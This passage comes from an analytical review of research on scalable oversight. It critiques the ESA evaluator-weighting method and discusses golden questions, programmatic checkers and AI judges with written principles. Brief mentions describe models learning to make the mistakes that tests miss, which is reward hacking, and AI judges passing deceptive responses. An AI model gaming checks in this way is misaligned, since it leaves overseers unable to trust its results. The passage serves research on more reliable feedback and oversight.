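The paper says that in this last case ESA reduces every evaluator's weight to zero and falls back on choosing at random, which the paper calls fail-safe. The algorithm as written cannot do this, because step 4 rescales the weights to add up to 1. If all ten evaluators share a bias, every weighted average of their ratings has the same bias. A fail-safe would need another rule, such as ignoring the ratings when even the best evaluator's audit error is too large.

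### How much do the audits give away?

The settings listed for the Hopper test give the true reward as the internal signal that ESA uses for its audits. Elsewhere, the paper describes this signal as a simpler check of whether the robot moves when it makes an effort. If the list is right, the agent had about 5,000 direct readings of the true reward, which it was supposed to be unable to observe. The test would then show that ESA can use the true reward to find honest evaluators, but not that a simple check is enough.

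None of the comparison methods used the audits, so the tests do not show how much the evaluators contributed. In the bandit test, 500 of the 5,000 steps include an audit on average. If the audits are spread evenly, each action gets 50, and averaging them reduces the random error to about a seventh of a single audit's. An agent that learned only from the audits might have done well too.

Ghasemi and Crowley intend the audits only for checking evaluators, because they expect audits to be too sparse and crude to learn from. Their concern has some merit. In the next table, A is still worth 1 and B is worth 0. Everyone rates A correctly, but eight of ten evaluators overrate B, as before, and now the audits overrate it too.

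| Evaluators overrate B by | Audits overrate B by | Audit error on B, honest and biased evaluators | ESA picks | Training on audits alone picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 and 4 | A | B |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | A | A |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.6 | B | A |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | B | B |

In the first row, the audits are a bad reward but good enough to show which evaluators are worse. In the third, the audits would be a good enough reward, but ESA picks the wrong evaluators because the audits are closer to the biased ratings than to the honest ones. ESA therefore suits cases where the audits are crude and the evaluators are badly biased. When the bias is modest, it may be better to use the audits as the reward. A comparison with an agent trained only on audits would have shown which case the tests resemble.

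### What the robustness theorem leaves out

Ghasemi and Crowley's main theorem is about evaluators who adjust their bias to keep their influence. It assumes that the audit value equals the latent reward on average and that its average error is σ. An honest evaluator then has an average audit error of σ, while one with a bias of δ has an average audit error of at least δ − σ. An evaluator whose bias is above 2σ must therefore lose weight relative to honest ones.

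A safety rule does not meet this assumption. For example, a rule that detects only lava does not measure how good the other squares are, so it is not an unbiased estimate of latent reward. The theorem covers audits that match the true reward much more closely than the simple checks the method is supposed to rely on.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about biases below 2σ, although Ghasemi and Crowley describe evaluators with these biases as no longer effectively adversarial. Whether such evaluators are harmless depends on how close the actions are. If σ is 1, the theorem does not rule out eight evaluators who each overrate B by 2, which is enough to put B ahead of A.

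If audit errors are symmetric, even a small bias raises an evaluator's average error, so enough audits should reveal it. If the errors are skewed, a biased evaluator can have a lower average error than an honest one. Suppose an action succeeds 30 percent of the time, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the audit records the outcome. The latent reward is 0.3, so the audit is right on average. An honest evaluator who reports 0.3 has an average error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. An evaluator who always reports 0 has an average error of only 0.3, so ESA gives more and more weight to the dishonest report. If another action is always worth 0.1, and both evaluators say so, the agent will end up choosing that worse action.

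Squaring the errors would correct this. The honest evaluator would then average 0.21 and the other 0.30.

### Evaluators who pass the audits

The grid test depends on whether the agent can collect the candy repeatedly, which Ghasemi and Crowley don't specify. The average rating for the candy is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 7.98. If the agent gets this on every visit, stepping on and off the square forever is worth nearly 400 at the test's discount factor of 0.99, compared with at most 20 for the goal. If the agent gets it only once, it can take the candy and then go to the goal. For an agent that starts in the corner opposite the goal, the candy lies on one of the shortest routes, so taking it would add no steps.

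The audits in this test also don't concern the candy. Ghasemi and Crowley specify an audit value only for lava, which the biased evaluators rate 49 points too high. One audited step into lava multiplies these evaluators' weight by exp(−0.5 × 49), or about 2 in 100 billion, which in effect removes them. On average, the agent will step into lava about ten times before one of those steps is audited. That is harmless in a simulation, but a real system could not learn about its evaluators this way if the mistakes were dangerous.

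Audits about lava correct the ratings of candy only because the same evaluators make both errors in the simulation. Suppose eight evaluators favour flattering answers about politics but are better at arithmetic than the two honest ones by 0.1 on average. If every audit concerns arithmetic, the ratio of the eight evaluators' total weight to that of the honest two rises from 4 to 4 × exp(0.5 × 0.1 × 100), or about 590, after 100 audits. The audits then make the political feedback worse, because the honest evaluators lose the little influence they had. Separate weights for each subject would avoid this, but feedback on a subject without audits would still be unchecked.

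The evaluators in the grid and Hopper tests are also simpler than the ones Ghasemi and Crowley define. Their definition makes sycophantic bias depend on the agent's policy, but the simulated evaluators add the same 10 points for candy and penalise the robot's speed by the same rule throughout training. The strategic evaluators in the bandit test do change, but they respond to losing influence rather than to the agent's choice of actions. The tests therefore provide little evidence about feedback that changes with the agent's behaviour.

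ESA may also adapt slowly when an evaluator's reliability changes, because it never discounts old errors. Suppose the eight biased evaluators are off by 1 in each of 200 audits, then become accurate just as the other two start making errors of the same size. The eight would need almost 200 more audits, or about 2,000 steps, to regain equal weight. Until then, the agent would learn mostly from the two who are now wrong. Gradually discounting old errors would fix this, but it would also let biased evaluators regain influence by giving accurate feedback for a while.

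### Questions with known answers

Companies that pay people to label data often include questions whose answers they already know, called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this works for comparisons of chatbot answers. In one version of the paper's model, an annotator judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. The company cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

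If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong decision about the bonus would fall exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, grew. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can save effort by being less careful, down to a level where the outcome is uncertain again. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss, compared with setting the effort directly, then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). By this formula, a company using 100 golden questions would need about 320 in total to halve its loss.

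They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. The answers must be clear, and the questions must look like all the others, since annotators could otherwise put effort into only the golden questions. In an experiment with 90 people, annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest than those who missed at least one. Obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", produced a smaller gap.

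Golden questions of this kind detect carelessness much better than shared bias. Liu and colleagues assume that a fully committed annotator reports the correct preference, so an annotator who sincerely likes flattery would count as fully committed. Their choice of questions could make this worse. They use the comparisons that a reward model predicts with the most confidence, and show that these predictions match human labels over 90 percent of the time on most datasets. If the human labels favour flattery, the reward model may confidently rate a flattering answer as better, and a careful annotator who disagrees would fail the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the questions, which would help if the experts don't share the bias.

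The checks behind the Community Alignment dataset have a similar limit, because they would not identify an annotator who carefully explains why the more agreeable answer is better. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the dataset's creators gave annotators ten training tasks and attention tests, and asked them to explain 28 percent of their choices in writing. They removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, for good reasons such as repeated low-quality feedback, copied text and suspected use of AI to write the explanations.

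To detect a bias that evaluators share, a developer would need golden questions on which that bias favors a wrong answer, such as a choice between a polite wrong answer and a blunt right one. These questions are easy to write about established facts but much harder to write about personal advice, where flattery may do more damage and experts may disagree about the right answer.

### Programs that check the work

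For some tasks, developers can replace human evaluators with a program that checks the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on a piece of code. The main remaining errors are wrong answers that the program accepts and right answers that it rejects. Rad and colleagues find that random errors of these kinds leave the direction of learning unchanged as long as the program accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

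The checker's errors still slow training. In their analysis, training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. Errors also slow the final stage of learning, where doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining error to a quarter with a perfect checker, but only halves it if the checker rejects some right answers.

El Mansouri and colleagues measured error rates on school mathematics for a reward model rather than a program. Those rates give a J of 0.59, so if the errors were random, training would take about 1.7 times as long as with a perfect checker.

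Rad and colleagues point out that training with a checker makes successful answers more common, so even with a perfect checker, a model can learn only if it already produces a right answer occasionally. In their analysis, training also concentrates on whichever correct method was most common at the start, and the other correct methods disappear.

The main weakness is still the assumption that errors are random. The errors in Rad and colleagues' Python experiments were artificial and met this assumption by design. Real tests miss particular mistakes, and a model can learn to make those mistakes, as Egashira and colleagues' models did. Rad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because harder programming tasks tend to have less complete tests and models increasingly write the tests themselves. They allow for error rates that change during training, so J could start positive and become negative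 later.

### AI judges with written principles

For tasks that no program can check, developers can ask a language model to compare answers according to written principles. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, works this way. Ghasemi and Crowley note that it produces new feedback, while ESA only decides which existing feedback to use. Written principles have an advantage over human raters' tastes because anyone can read them and object. A language model also costs less per answer than a person, so it can check far more of the agent's work.

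But the principles a judge applies may favour agreement, as the supportive grading rules did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 2026 experiment. The judge may also apply them incorrectly. Williams and colleagues used a judge as a filter, and it often passed responses that were deceptive under its own instructions.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap, as they did in Kohli's 2026 panel of nine models. An AI judge is useful for auditing human raters only to the extent that its errors differ from theirs. If the judge overrates flattery by more than half as much as the biased raters do, ESA would favour those raters, as in the last two rows of the table on biased audits.

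Developers can measure some of a judge's errors by giving it questions with known answers. This takes little work and avoids the problem of annotators who try hard only when tested. But the measurement applies to other questions only if the judge makes similar errors on them, just as identifying evaluators who are wrong about lava helps with candy only if the same evaluators are wrong about both. Few questions about personal advice or politics have agreed answers, so someone still has to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts on these topics with careful human judgements, and decide whose judgements to use.
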